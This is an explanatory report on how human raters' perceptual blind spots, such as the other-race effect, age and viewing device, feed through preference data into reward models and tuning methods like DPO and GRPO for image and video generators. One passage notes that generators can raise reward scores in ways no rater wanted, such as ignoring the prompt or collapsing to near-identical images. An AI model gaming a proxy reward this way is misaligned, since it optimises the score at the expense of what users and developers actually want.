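# Perceptual blind spots of human raters and what image models learn from them

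## How do people's judgments of images become a training signal?

Image and video generators turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture or a clip. Most current ones are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided at each step by the prompt, until an image remains. Developers first train such a model on a very large collection of captioned images, and then usually on a smaller set that people have picked for quality. Many then add preference tuning, which is further training that moves the generator towards outputs that people prefer, or that a model predicts they would prefer. Raters are the people whose judgments developers use to train the generator in this way or to evaluate it afterwards.

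Developers use human raters because training on good examples does not teach a model everything. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026), a report on small image models, lists style consistency, composition, overall aesthetics and steady adherence to the prompt as qualities that such training does not fully capture. People can usually say which of two pictures is better in these respects. But raters can only mark down faults they notice, and people do not perceive all faces and scenes equally well. Whether the generator learns those limits depends on how developers use the raters' choices to train it.

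### From a choice to a score

A generator given the prompt "photograph of an old man reading on a park bench in afternoon sun" produces two images. In image A, the light is warm and the face is crisp, but the man's shadow falls to the left and the bench's to the right, which is impossible when the sun is the only light source. Image B has consistent shadows but looks greyer and flatter. A rater sees the two side by side and picks A. The developer stores the prompt, both images and the choice, but often not the reason for it. The rater may have missed the inconsistent shadows, or may have noticed them and still preferred A.

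The wording of the question varies between datasets. The instruction in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of such choices, is "Click the image you personally prefer" (quoted in Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*).

Raters cannot judge every image that a generator produces during training. Developers therefore usually collect human feedback, train a reward model on the raters' choices, and then use that model to change the generator. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) outlines this sequence. The reward model is a second network that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number as a proxy for human preference.

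The standard way to fit one rests on a formula by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, whose *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs* (1952) still turns up in the references of *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video. It links two scores to the chance that one image beats the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(A,c)}}{e^{r(A,c)} + e^{r(B,c)}} = \sigma\big(r(A,c) - r(B,c)\big)$$

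Here $c$ is the prompt, and $r(A,c)$ and $r(B,c)$ are the scores that the reward model gives images A and B for that prompt. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

Suppose the untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The formula converts the gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a rater picks A. The penalty is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.37 if the rater picked A and 1.17 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over many thousands of pairs. If seven in ten raters choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85.

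This formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Adding ten points to every image's score changes no prediction, so a score has no meaning by itself, and scores from different reward models are not comparable. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, one generated face received 20.52 from PickScore and 0.30 from HPSv2.1, two widely used reward models. An even split among raters pulls the gap towards zero, whether the images are equally good or the raters cannot see the difference between them.

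### What developers do with the score

One method does without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator straight on the pairs. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on language models, where the method began, gives the quantity that training minimises. In simpler notation it is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\tau\,[\,s(A) - s(B)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(A) = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(A)}$$

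Here A is the output that the rater chose and B is the one that the rater rejected. The term $p_{\text{new}}(A)$ is the probability that the generator in training assigns to A for the given prompt, $p_{\text{old}}(A)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before tuning, and $s(B)$ has the same form for B. The number $\tau$ is a scaling constant, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score replaced by $s$, which measures how much more likely the output has become since tuning began. Training lowers the loss by making images like A more likely, relative to the frozen copy, than images like B. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO to address structural distortion, unstable sampling and "perceptible synthetic artifacts". Because people label the pairs, the pairs can penalise only the artefacts that people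 perceive.

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces several new outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several recent teams use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it, which compares each output with others for the same prompt. *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a report on a Russian video generator, describes one example. The developers generate ten clips per prompt, differing only in their starting noise, and score each clip on eight measures. They subtract the group's average from each score, combine the results with fixed weights, and train the generator towards clips above the average and away from clips below it. Two of the measures, HPSv3 and VideoAlign, are reward models for the picture, with weights of 1.5 and 1.0. The other six measure the sound and its timing. The clips at this stage are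 512 by 768 pixels, smaller than the Full HD final output, so no reward model scores the finest detail that viewers will see.

Alibaba's Qwen team also uses a form of GRPO. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the team built separate reward models from separate sets of human preference annotations. One is only for portraits and rewards plausible anatomy, accurate facial proportions and realistic skin and hair. Raters' perception of faces is therefore a direct training target for this generator. The team also changes the reward models' weights during training so that no single score dominates. A generator can raise a score in ways that no rater wanted. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists known cases: high-scoring images that ignore the prompt, and generators that turn every starting noise into much the same picture.

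A reward model is itself a network, so a developer can calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the score and pass that information back into the generator. This method, called training by reward gradients, takes a lot of memory because the calculation has to run backwards through the denoising steps. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common way to reduce this, DRaFT-K, which goes back through only the last K steps. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) reports that directly maximising the combined score of several reward models was more efficient and effective for ByteDance's video generator than DPO, GRPO or an older reinforcement learning method, PPO. Tencent trained HunyuanImage 3.0 with DPO, then a variant of GRPO, and then a gradient method, SRPO, which the engineers aimed at oversaturated colour, incoherent lighting and poor skin texture.

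The score can also improve a picture without changing the generator at all. A diffusion model's output depends on its starting noise, and some starting points lead to better-scoring images. Abdel Magid and colleagues write the search as

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} R\big(G_\theta(\varepsilon, p), p\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise, $p$ the prompt, $G_\theta$ the generator with its parameters frozen, and $R$ the reward model. The procedure begins with random noise and nudges it repeatedly in the direction that raises the score. A cruder version generates many images and keeps the best-scoring one. Developers use reward models in the same spirit to filter training data, and to compare finished generators when they have no raters to hand.

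The survey *Video Generation Models* (2026) groups the corresponding work on video under reinforcement learning, preference optimisation and reward modelling, and describes newer reward models that score identity and physics as well as the look of single frames. ByteDance attributes gains in motion, visual aesthetics and sound in *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) to a multi-dimensional reward model. Mannering and colleagues report that most open-weight image models on the LMArena leaderboard have gone through some form of preference tuning.

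The largest American companies disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists reinforcement learning "from human and critic feedback" among its safety measures but does not connect it with picture quality. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions training data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, but does not describe preference tuning. These documents do not show how much raters' tastes shaped either generator.

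Some reward signals at least partly bypass human raters. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) trained a reward model for images without collecting any comparisons. It assumed that real photographs were better than images from the fine-tuned generator, and that those were better than images from the same generator before fine-tuning. It then used DRaFT-K to raise the probability that the reward model would rank a generated image above a real one. Human judgment still entered the process, because the real examples came from the 153,000 fine-tuning images, which annotators had chosen for composition, lighting and general appeal. Other systems take their reward from software that detects synthetic images. *PortraitGen* (2026), a paper on photorealistic portraits, credits one of them, RealGen, with reducing oily-looking skin but finds that it still struggles with distorted structure. Detectors evidently have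 blind spots too, though not necessarily the same ones as people.

### "Which is better?" and "which is real?"

All the choices so far answer a preference question. The best-known place that asks it in public is Arena, formerly LMArena, a website that researchers from Berkeley created. A visitor enters a prompt, receives outputs from two unnamed models, and votes for one. The site turns the votes into ratings of the kind that chess players have, called Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A wins a vote against model B is

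$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in other units, applied to whole generators instead of single images. In the simplest version, each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, and more of them when the result is a surprise. Mannering and colleagues, who simulated such a leaderboard, started every competitor at 1500 with a step size of 64, so that a win against an equal opponent earned 32 points.

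Small leads can look large in this system. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that in April 2026 ByteDance's generator of that name ranked first for text-to-video with a rating of 1450, 79 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. By the formula, voters would choose it over Veo 3.1 in about 61% of direct comparisons. Its 29-point lead in the image-to-video ranking corresponds to 54%. According to the report, an Arena vote reflects visual quality, realism of motion, coherence over time and adherence to the prompt all at once, so the rating cannot show which of them decided the votes.

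Companies run similar comparisons in private. For HunyuanImage 3.0, Tencent had more than 100 professional evaluators compare images from 1,000 prompts and answer "good", "same" or "bad" based on overall impression. Each model generated one image per prompt, with no cherry-picking. Google DeepMind's model card gives Elo ratings from human evaluations for sixteen kinds of task, from rendering text to editing by doodle, but none for photographic realism.

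Unlike a preference question, a realism question has a right answer. In a real-or-fake test, viewers see photographs and generated images, singly or in pairs, and say which are which. The experimenter knows the answers and can count the mistakes. ByteDance ran such a study for Seedance 2.0, asking evaluators to tell its clips from real footage, and fed the results into what it calls in its report "our aesthetic tuning process". So judgments of realism can enter training too, though developers describe this far less often than the use of preference votes.

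The two questions can have opposite answers for the same pair of images. Mannering and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, for an attractive face and GPT-Image-2, from 2026, for an unattractive one. All four reward models in the comparison scored the Stable Diffusion face higher, for instance 0.79 against 0.51 on ImageReward, even though it has artefacts that anyone can see. The high score therefore cannot come from faults too subtle for people to notice.

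Realism can mean either fidelity or apparent realism. Fidelity is how closely an image matches what a real photograph of the subject could show. Apparent realism is how real the image looks to human viewers. If most people take image A, the old man on his bench, for a photograph, it has apparent realism but not fidelity, because no camera could have recorded those two shadows under one sun. A defect is a departure from fidelity in a generated image, so the shadows are a defect even if nobody notices them.

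Images can also differ in apparent realism when they don't differ in fidelity. Mannering and colleagues describe an experiment by Makowski and others in which people saw only real faces and classified each as real or AI-generated. The more attractive faces seemed more real. Some developers instruct raters to judge "fidelity", but a rater who sees just the picture can judge only its apparent realism.

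### Measuring what a viewer can tell apart

The percentage of right answers in a real-or-fake test depends on both a viewer's ability and their bias towards one answer. A suspicious viewer catches most generated images but also mistakes many photographs for fakes, while a trusting viewer accepts most photographs but misses many generated images. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates ability from bias. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well a viewer tells two kinds of image apart, whichever answer they lean towards. The criterion is how much evidence the viewer needs before giving a certain answer, such as "generated".

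Suppose two viewers each look at 100 generated images and 100 photographs. A hit is a generated image the viewer calls generated, and a false alarm is a photograph the viewer calls generated.

| | Suspicious viewer | Trusting viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 100 generated images | 84 | 50 |
| False alarms, out of 100 photographs | 50 | 16 |
| Right answers, out of 200 | 134 | 134 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
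| Criterion for answering "generated", c | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The calculation uses the function $z$, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 lies at 0, and 0.84 lies at about 0.99. With $H$ for the proportion of hits and $F$ for the proportion of false alarms, the suspicious viewer's sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) = z(0.84) - z(0.50) = 0.99 - 0 = 0.99$$

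The criterion is $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$. It is negative when the viewer needs little evidence to answer "generated" and positive when the viewer needs a lot.

The trusting viewer misses 50 generated images and the suspicious viewer misses 16, but they are equally good at telling generated images from real ones. Counting only the misses would wrongly suggest that the trusting viewer is worse at this. The same mistake is easy to make when comparing groups of faces. If viewers accept more generated faces of one group as real, they may perceive those faces less precisely, or they may just be more willing to answer "real" for that group. Distinguishing between these explanations requires also counting false alarms, which are real faces judged to be generated.

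A d′ of zero means that a viewer is equally likely to label a photograph or a generated image as "generated", and so cannot tell them apart. Under the theory's usual assumptions, a viewer with a middling d′ of 0.99 who saw a photograph and a generated image side by side would pick out the photograph about 76% of the time.

Preference votes have no right answer, so they contain no hits or false alarms. Researchers therefore can't calculate d′ from an Arena ranking or from raters' choices, however many they collect. A blind spot is a category of faces, scenes or defects in which raters notice departures from fidelity less well than in other categories. To find one, researchers need images whose defects are known in advance.

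Suppose a developer tunes an image generator on a million choices between pairs of images, and it still draws park benches with shadows pointing two ways. Perhaps the raters never noticed the shadows, in which case the remedy is better detection. Perhaps they noticed but cared more about the warm light, in which case the developer needs to ask them a different question. Or the generator may have been so bad at shadows from the start that hardly any pair included a correct version, in which case the raters need better images to compare. Only the first explanation is a limit of perception. It raises the central question of this report, whether training on such judgments stops improving images at the point where people stop detecting errors.

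## Who rates the images, and under what conditions?

Whether people notice an error in an image depends on who is looking and how closely. Much of what is publicly known about raters comes from a few datasets, and researchers still use choices that people made in 2023. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on fast image generators, lists among its data 851,293 pairs from one of these datasets and about 798,000 choices from another.

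### Four public datasets

In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues describe a web app for generating images. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user picks again. The team recruited unpaid users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. It considers this a strength because the users wanted the images for themselves.

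The other three datasets rely mainly on hired raters. For *ImageReward* (2023), Xu, Liu and colleagues recruited annotators for their dataset, ImageRewardDB, through a professional annotation company. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues contracted a team of 57 people to annotate HPDv2. Ma, Shui and colleagues introduced its successor, HPDv3, in *HPSv3* (2025), where they thank the crowdsourcing platform Fuxi Youling for supplying annotators. All four teams also trained reward models on their data, named PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3.

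| | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Kirstain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
| Raters | 6,394 unpaid web users | Annotators from a company | 50 labellers and 7 checkers on contract | Crowd annotators, 9 to 19 per pair |
| Reported demographics | None | Education: 95.8% had at least college level | Gender, age, education, employment | Gender, age, some occupations |
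| Task wording | "Click the image you personally prefer" | "rank them from good to bad", after scoring each image | "rank images from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal" | "choose the one you prefer" |
| Entry requirement | Gmail or Discord account | Test of agreement with the researchers and other annotators | Trial ranking of 300 groups of images | At least 16 of 20 test pairs right, by the verdict of professional artists |
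| Later checks | Bans for judging too fast | An inspector reviews every annotation | Checkers review at least 10% of tasks | Many raters judge the same pair |
| Agreement | 68.0%, outside judges with users | 65.3%, between annotators | 78.1%, between annotators | 76.5%, average "convergence" |

The ImageRewardDB procedure comes closest to a search for defects. Before ranking the images, annotators score each one from 1 to 7 for fidelity and tick boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. They reported malformed bodies in about 21% of images. But the examples in their instructions are obvious defects, such as a Spider-Man with more than two legs or a unicorn with several horns. Under the HPDv2 guidelines, raters should rank an attractive, faithful image above one that fits the prompt better but is badly distorted or blurred. HPDv3 raters give a single verdict that covers fine detail, artistry,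 aesthetics and the match with the text. None of the instructions mentions shadows or reflections.

### Whose eyes are they?

The four papers describe their raters without giving their ethnicity or country. This matters because people tend to tell apart and recognise faces of their own racial group better than those of other groups, which is known as the other-race effect. Without this information, readers can't tell which faces in a dataset belong to a different racial group from the rater's.

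Xu and colleagues gave their annotators prompts machine-translated into Chinese and referred to "the Chinese cultural environment" in their instructions. Wu and colleagues state wages in yuan and warn that machine translation can garble names. These details suggest that most raters for these two datasets probably lived in China, but even if they did, we would still know little about the faces any individual rater was used to seeing. Pick-a-Pic's users could have lived almost anywhere.

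Mixing the datasets makes the problem worse. HPSv3 learned from about 1.5 million pairs: 652,000 new comparisons, 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPDv2, 120,000 from ImageRewardDB and 150,000 choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. Kandinsky 6.0 uses HPSv3 as a reward, so part of its training signal comes from a mixture of raters whose ethnic make-up nobody can reconstruct.

Pick-a-Pic attaches an anonymous identifier to each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to group the choices of the 631 most active users and learn each person's taste. The same grouping could show whether some users overlook a defect that others penalise, but not whether the difference is related to ethnicity or age. HPDv2 choices cannot be grouped this way because Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made each one.

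### What agreement can and cannot show

The agreement figures in the table measure different things. Two people who choose by tossing a coin agree half the time. For Pick-a-Pic, friends and colleagues of the researchers tried to match the choices of users whose intentions they did not know. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, which is above half because the scoring rule gives half credit for some ties. Ma and colleagues report a different measure, "convergence". HPDv2 scores 59.9% on it, far below the 78.1% agreement between two annotators reported in the HPDv2 paper.

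Raters also agree less when the images are closer in quality. Wu and colleagues' raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. They agreed 67.3% of the time when comparing real photographs with DALL·E 2 images. High agreement may therefore partly reflect a dataset full of easy comparisons.

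Raters can agree closely and still miss defects. If ten people all miss the impossible shadows in the park-bench picture and choose it for its warm light, they agree perfectly. Entry tests and inspections compare raters with other people, so they can expose carelessness but not an error that everyone makes.

Filtering for agreement may remove useful information. Ma and colleagues excluded newly annotated pairs with a confidence score below 0.95 when they trained HPSv3. If a third of the raters vote against an image because they notice a malformed ear, while the rest vote for it because they like its lighting, the pair will probably be excluded.

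### Time, pay and attention

Neither Kirstain and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report how long a judgment took. Ma and colleagues give times for only two sample pairs out of more than a million, too few to show what was typical. Raters took an average of 9.6 seconds on one pair and 5.7 on the other. Individual times ranged from 0.9 to 22.8 seconds, and the fastest raters can hardly have read the prompt and compared the images.

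The second sample pair consisted of a real photograph and a generated image. According to the paper, nearly all of the 19 raters "incorrectly identified the real image as synthetic". But their instruction was to choose the image they preferred. They may have liked the generated one better, so their votes cannot show that they were fooled.

Raters might scrutinize images better if they have more time. In the study by Mannering and colleagues, participants who took longer over the survey tended to be less swayed by attractive faces, but not to a statistically significant degree. A much larger experiment on photorealism found that display time affects how well people tell generated images from photographs.

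Pay varies widely. Wu and colleagues' checklist lists pay of 20 yuan an hour for labellers, a little under three dollars, and 25 yuan for checkers. *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that its five annotators earned $30 an hour. These studies do not test whether higher pay makes raters look more closely. Low pay does not necessarily mean a frantic pace. The HPDv2 training set contains 107,515 groups of four images, each ranked by one person, and the whole collection took 80 days. That averages about 27 groups per labeller per day, although the work may have come in bursts.

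Large crowd platforms use technical means to keep quick raters attentive. For *KonVid-150k* (2019), a study of the quality of ordinary videos, workers on Figure Eight, now Appen, rated more than 150,000 clips, with five workers per clip. The web page hid the playback controls, locked all other clips while one was playing, and accepted no rating until the clip had ended. Each row of 15 clips included three test clips, but these were either excellent or bad, so a worker could pass the tests without noticing anything subtle. Each page held 150 clips, so workers could easily have become tired.

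Other votes come from ordinary use. Midjourney offers four images for each prompt, and Ma and colleagues collected its users' selections from Discord. These users were choosing a picture to keep. They had not passed the researchers' entry test, and nobody had asked them to check for faults.

### Raters for video and inside companies

Video gives raters more to inspect, and a defect may last only a fraction of a second. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset made with the Kling team at the Chinese company Kuaishou. It contains 182,000 pairs formed from 108,000 clips, each three to six seconds long, made with 12 generators. Hired "professional annotators" compared each pair separately on visual quality, motion and match with the prompt, with ties allowed. Separate verdicts keep a beautiful frame from hiding bad motion in the data,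 though the frame may still influence how a rater judges the motion.

Smaller projects train their raters more closely. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators practised on 30 to 50 videos per pilot round, and reviewers later spot-checked 10–20% of the data. Its agreement figures come from two trials of only 30 items each. The earlier *VideoScore* (2024) acknowledges that agreement on a few trial examples may not represent the whole dataset and that some annotations contain errors.

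Even experienced raters who are looking for faults don't always see the same ones. *MotionInsight* (2026) recruited 21 students and researchers with video experience to judge defects in motion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.80 on whether objects stayed consistent, but 0.68 on whether motion was continuous. When they named the causes of a failure, the average overlap between two raters' lists was 0.61, where 1 means identical lists.

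Companies' technical reports tend to describe the comparisons in more detail than the people who make them. ByteDance's *Seedance 1.0* describes three reward models, one for basics such as stable structure, one for motion and one for aesthetics. They are trained on human preferences between pairs of videos, including clips from different stages of the generator's own training, but the passage on feedback data does not describe the labellers. Tencent describes its evaluators for HunyuanImage 3.0 as professionals, but they compared finished models. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (2026), which concerns an unnamed internal model, mentions a "human artist" who gave overall verdicts of good, same or bad. The paper recommends this format because raters can call two outputs equal when the differences are subtle.

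### What changes when viewers hunt for fakes

Tests whose answers can be marked right or wrong show more directly how much the viewer and the setting matter. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 online between August 2025 and January 2026. They took 70 face photographs from a public collection. In July 2025, they had ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 each write a prompt to recreate every photograph and generate a portrait from that prompt. Each participant saw ten photographs and ten generated portraits, one at a time and without a time limit, and labelled each "REAL" or "AI".

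Mean accuracy was 85.2%, and computer users beat phone users by 3.65 percentage points. Based on the published averages, phone users correctly labelled about 84% of the generated portraits and 85% of the photographs. If each group is treated as a single viewer, sensitivity (d′) is about 2.0 for phone users, with almost no bias towards either answer, and about 2.4 for computer users. The two groups therefore differed in how well they told the images apart, not just in how readily they called an image generated.

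Accuracy fell by 0.61 points per year of age on phones and 0.23 on computers, or about 24 and 9 points over 40 years. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men. There was no such gap on computers, but few older people used one. Participants who felt confident about spotting AI images, or saw them often, did better, and these two factors statistically accounted for part of the decline with age.

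Participants chose their own device, so the gap between devices may reflect differences between the people as well as between the screens. People also tend to use phones amid distractions and in poor light, which Kim and Kim did not measure. The generator mattered more than the device. Phone users correctly labelled 88.3% of the Imagen 3 portraits but only 79.9% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits, and accuracy also fell faster with age for the latter. If harder images generally widen the gap between age groups, raters' age will matter more as generators improve, but two generators are too few to establish that pattern.

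The hired raters seem to have been a good age for the task. Of the 57 HPDv2 raters, 50 were in the age bands up to 35, and 89% of the HPDv3 raters were between 18 and 40. Neither paper's description of the annotation states whether the raters worked on phones or computers.

The 85% figure still probably overstates how closely raters look when asked only which image they prefer. Kim and Kim's volunteers knew that some portraits were fake and judged only whether each one was. They practised on four portraits with feedback, could pause between images, and finished after 20 portraits with a score and a playful title. A Pick-a-Pic user, by contrast, knows that both images are generated and has no reason to look for faults once one of them appeals more. The question can also affect the ratings. Mannering and colleagues found that attractiveness swayed raters less when they ranked faces for fidelity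 than when they ranked them for aesthetic preference.

Spotting a fake is also easier than finding a particular defect, because any clue is enough. Among phone users, those who reported relying on texture scored 4.0 points higher than otherwise similar participants, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. Someone who labels a portrait "AI" because of its waxy skin may not notice a malformed ear. Their answer counts as correct, but it does not show that they would penalise the ear in a preference vote.

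Preference raters have one advantage in that they see two images side by side. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators both score clips individually and compare them in pairs. The annotators could still tell apart clips they had scored identically, and reward models trained on the comparisons predicted preferences better than those trained on the scores. Preference raters also don't necessarily spend less time looking. In Ma and colleagues' two samples, raters took six to ten seconds on average for a pair of images, while Kim and Kim's phone users took about three seconds for a single generated portrait. If preference raters miss more, it is more likely because they are looking for something else.

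## Which faces do people perceive less precisely?

Psychologists usually measure the other-race effect, people's advantage with faces of their own racial group, using a recognition test. Participants study photographs of strangers, some from their own racial group and some from another. Later they see the same people mixed with new faces and say which ones they studied. Researchers count correctly recognised faces as hits and new faces mistaken for studied ones as false alarms, then use both to calculate sensitivity (d′) separately for each group of faces.

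In the most informative tests, called crossed designs, each group of viewers judges faces of every group. If only White viewers took part and did better with White faces, those photographs might have been easier to remember. But if East Asian viewers do better with the East Asian faces from the same set, differences between the photographs cannot fully explain the results.

Christian Meissner and John Brigham's 2001 meta-analysis reviewed thirty years of research on the other-race effect, which psychologists now treat as well established. The size of the effect varies between groups of viewers. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 East Asian and 20 White adults in Toronto two versions of a standard face memory test, one with Chinese faces and one with White faces. Both groups did better with faces of their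 own race. The average gap divided by its standard deviation across participants was 1.29 for the East Asian group and 0.57 for the White group. If the gaps follow a normal curve, about 90% of people like the East Asian participants and 72% of people like the White participants would do better with own-race faces.

On the Chinese faces, the two groups scored about equally. Shoura and colleagues suggest this is because the White participants were all locals of a very diverse city.

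In *The other-race effect does not rely on memory* (2011), Megreya, White and Burton found the effect in a matching task, where viewers compare faces that are on the screen together. The effect is therefore more relevant to image raters, who do not have to remember faces, than it would be if it were only a failure of memory.

### Why faces of another group look more alike

The simplest explanation is that people get better at telling apart the kinds of faces they see often. If so, a rater's ability to notice a defect in a face depends on which kinds of faces they have seen often, and their own ethnicity is only a rough guide to that. Brieke, Wilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Boundaries of the Other-Race Effect in Monoracial and Biracial Individuals*, tested young adults in the United States and found a smaller other-race effect in monoracial participants who had more contact with other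 racial groups. But people partly choose their contacts, so this does not prove that contact caused the difference.

The psychologist Tim Valentine gave the idea a geometric form in 1991. In his model, called face space, every face is a point, and each dimension is a way in which faces vary, such as the spacing of the eyes or the width of the nose. The average of the faces a person has seen, called the norm, lies at the centre. Typical faces lie near it, distinctive ones lie further out, and two faces look alike if their points are close together. One simple way to write the perceived distance between faces $a$ and $b$ is

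$$D(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k)^2}$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the positions of the two faces on dimension $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the viewer's perception gives to that dimension. Experience adjusts the weights to spread out the faces a person meets most. Faces of another group may differ from each other mainly on dimensions with low weights, so they bunch together.

If a generator makes a nose three units too wide, the defect moves the face by a distance of 3 for a viewer who gives nose width a weight of 1, but by only 1.5 for a viewer who gives it a weight of 0.25. The second viewer is more likely to miss the defect, even when looking carefully.

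Another possible explanation is that people process faces of other groups less holistically. Holistic processing means taking in a face as a whole, including the distances between its features, instead of part by part. If so, people should mainly miss wrong proportions in these faces, such as eyes set too far apart, but be about as good as usual at spotting a flaw in a single feature, such as a misshapen pupil. Researchers often test for holistic processing by turning faces upside down, which disrupts it.

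The categorisation-individuation account, which Hugenberg and colleagues set out in 2010, puts more weight on attention. Viewers notice that a face belongs to another group and attend to the features that mark the group at the expense of those that distinguish the individual. This account gives more reason to expect that raters can improve, because better instructions or incentives should help them notice more. It fits the pattern, described in the doctoral thesis *Neither black nor white* (2025), that people recognise faces of other racial groups less accurately but categorise them by race faster.

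The explanations can all be partly right. Ficco, Müller and colleagues (2023) reviewed brain-imaging studies in *Socio-cognitive, expertise-based and appearance-based accounts of the other-'race' effect* and concluded that expertise and social categorisation both contribute. They found little evidence that people are less motivated to process faces of other groups. How much each factor contributes may also depend on the groups. Shoura and colleagues cite evidence that experience matters more between Asian and White people, and social motivation more between Black and White people.

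### Do people look less, or see less?

The effect also appears when the experimenter fixes the viewing time, so a developer may not be able to remove it by making raters look longer. In a Toronto study, participants viewed each face for 300 milliseconds while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The recordings made it possible to distinguish own-race faces from one another better than other-race faces. Participants therefore seem to have extracted less information from other-race faces in the same viewing time. This may be because they paid less attention to those faces, so the result does not rule out the categorisation-individuation account.

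When people can look freely, they may also move their eyes differently over faces of their own age. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The own-age bias stems from distinctions in using holistic and part-based information*, describe eye-tracking work in which viewers explored the inner parts of own-age faces more actively and spent longer on the eyes. A rater could therefore spend equal time on two portraits and still inspect one less thoroughly. Recording the time per image, as some rating platforms do, would not reveal this.

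### Knowing what a normal face looks like

Recognising a person is different from noticing that a face is malformed. In *Judging Normality and Attractiveness in Faces*, Zhou, Short and colleagues (2016) tested how well people notice distorted faces. They recruited 24 White students in Canada and 24 Chinese students in China, almost none of whom had friends of the other race. On each trial, the students saw a photograph of a face for three seconds beside a copy whose inner features had been stretched outwards or squeezed inwards by 10%, 20% or 30%. They chose the more normal-looking face in one task and the face with the more expanded features in the other.

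The students picked the normal face 78% of the time for own-race faces and 73% of the time for other-race faces. Treating each average as a single viewer's score gives a d′ of about 1.1 for own-race faces and 0.9 for other-race faces. A general feeling that other-race faces look odd cannot explain the gap, because both pictures in a pair showed the same person. When asked which face was more expanded, the students were right 87% of the time for both races.

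They could therefore see the difference between the two pictures equally well but were less sure which one was wrong. A rater comparing two generated portraits has a harder task, because the portraits usually show different people and neither is a corrected copy of the other.

The gap of five percentage points is modest, and it may well be smaller among raters who grew up in mixed cities, because these students had unusually little contact with the other group. However, the gap did not detectably depend on how strong the distortion was, so this study gives no evidence that it disappears for larger defects.

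Zhou and colleagues also asked 80 students to rate undistorted faces for attractiveness on a seven-point scale. White students agreed with each other less about East Asian faces than about White ones; the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 1.41 points for East Asian faces and 1.33 for White faces. Chinese students showed no clear difference, possibly because they had seen many White faces in Western media. In preference data, such disagreement would shrink the score gaps that a reward model learns.

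### The own-age effect

People also tend to recognise faces of their own age better than faces of other ages. When planning their experiment, Sun and colleagues assumed a medium effect, f = 0.289, based on a 2012 review by Rhodes and Anastasi. For two groups of equal size, that is a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations.

Their experiment tested 31 Chinese students on faces of 20-year-olds and 4-year-olds. Each student looked at a fixed point, and a face appeared for 400 milliseconds with one eye at that point. The student then had to find it among four faces: an identical one, one that matched everywhere except that eye, one that matched only in that eye, and one that did not match at all. The students were more accurate with adult faces. They mistakenly chose the face that matched everywhere except the eye more often for adults, and the face that matched only in the eye more often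 for children. This suggests that they took in more of the whole face when it was an adult's.

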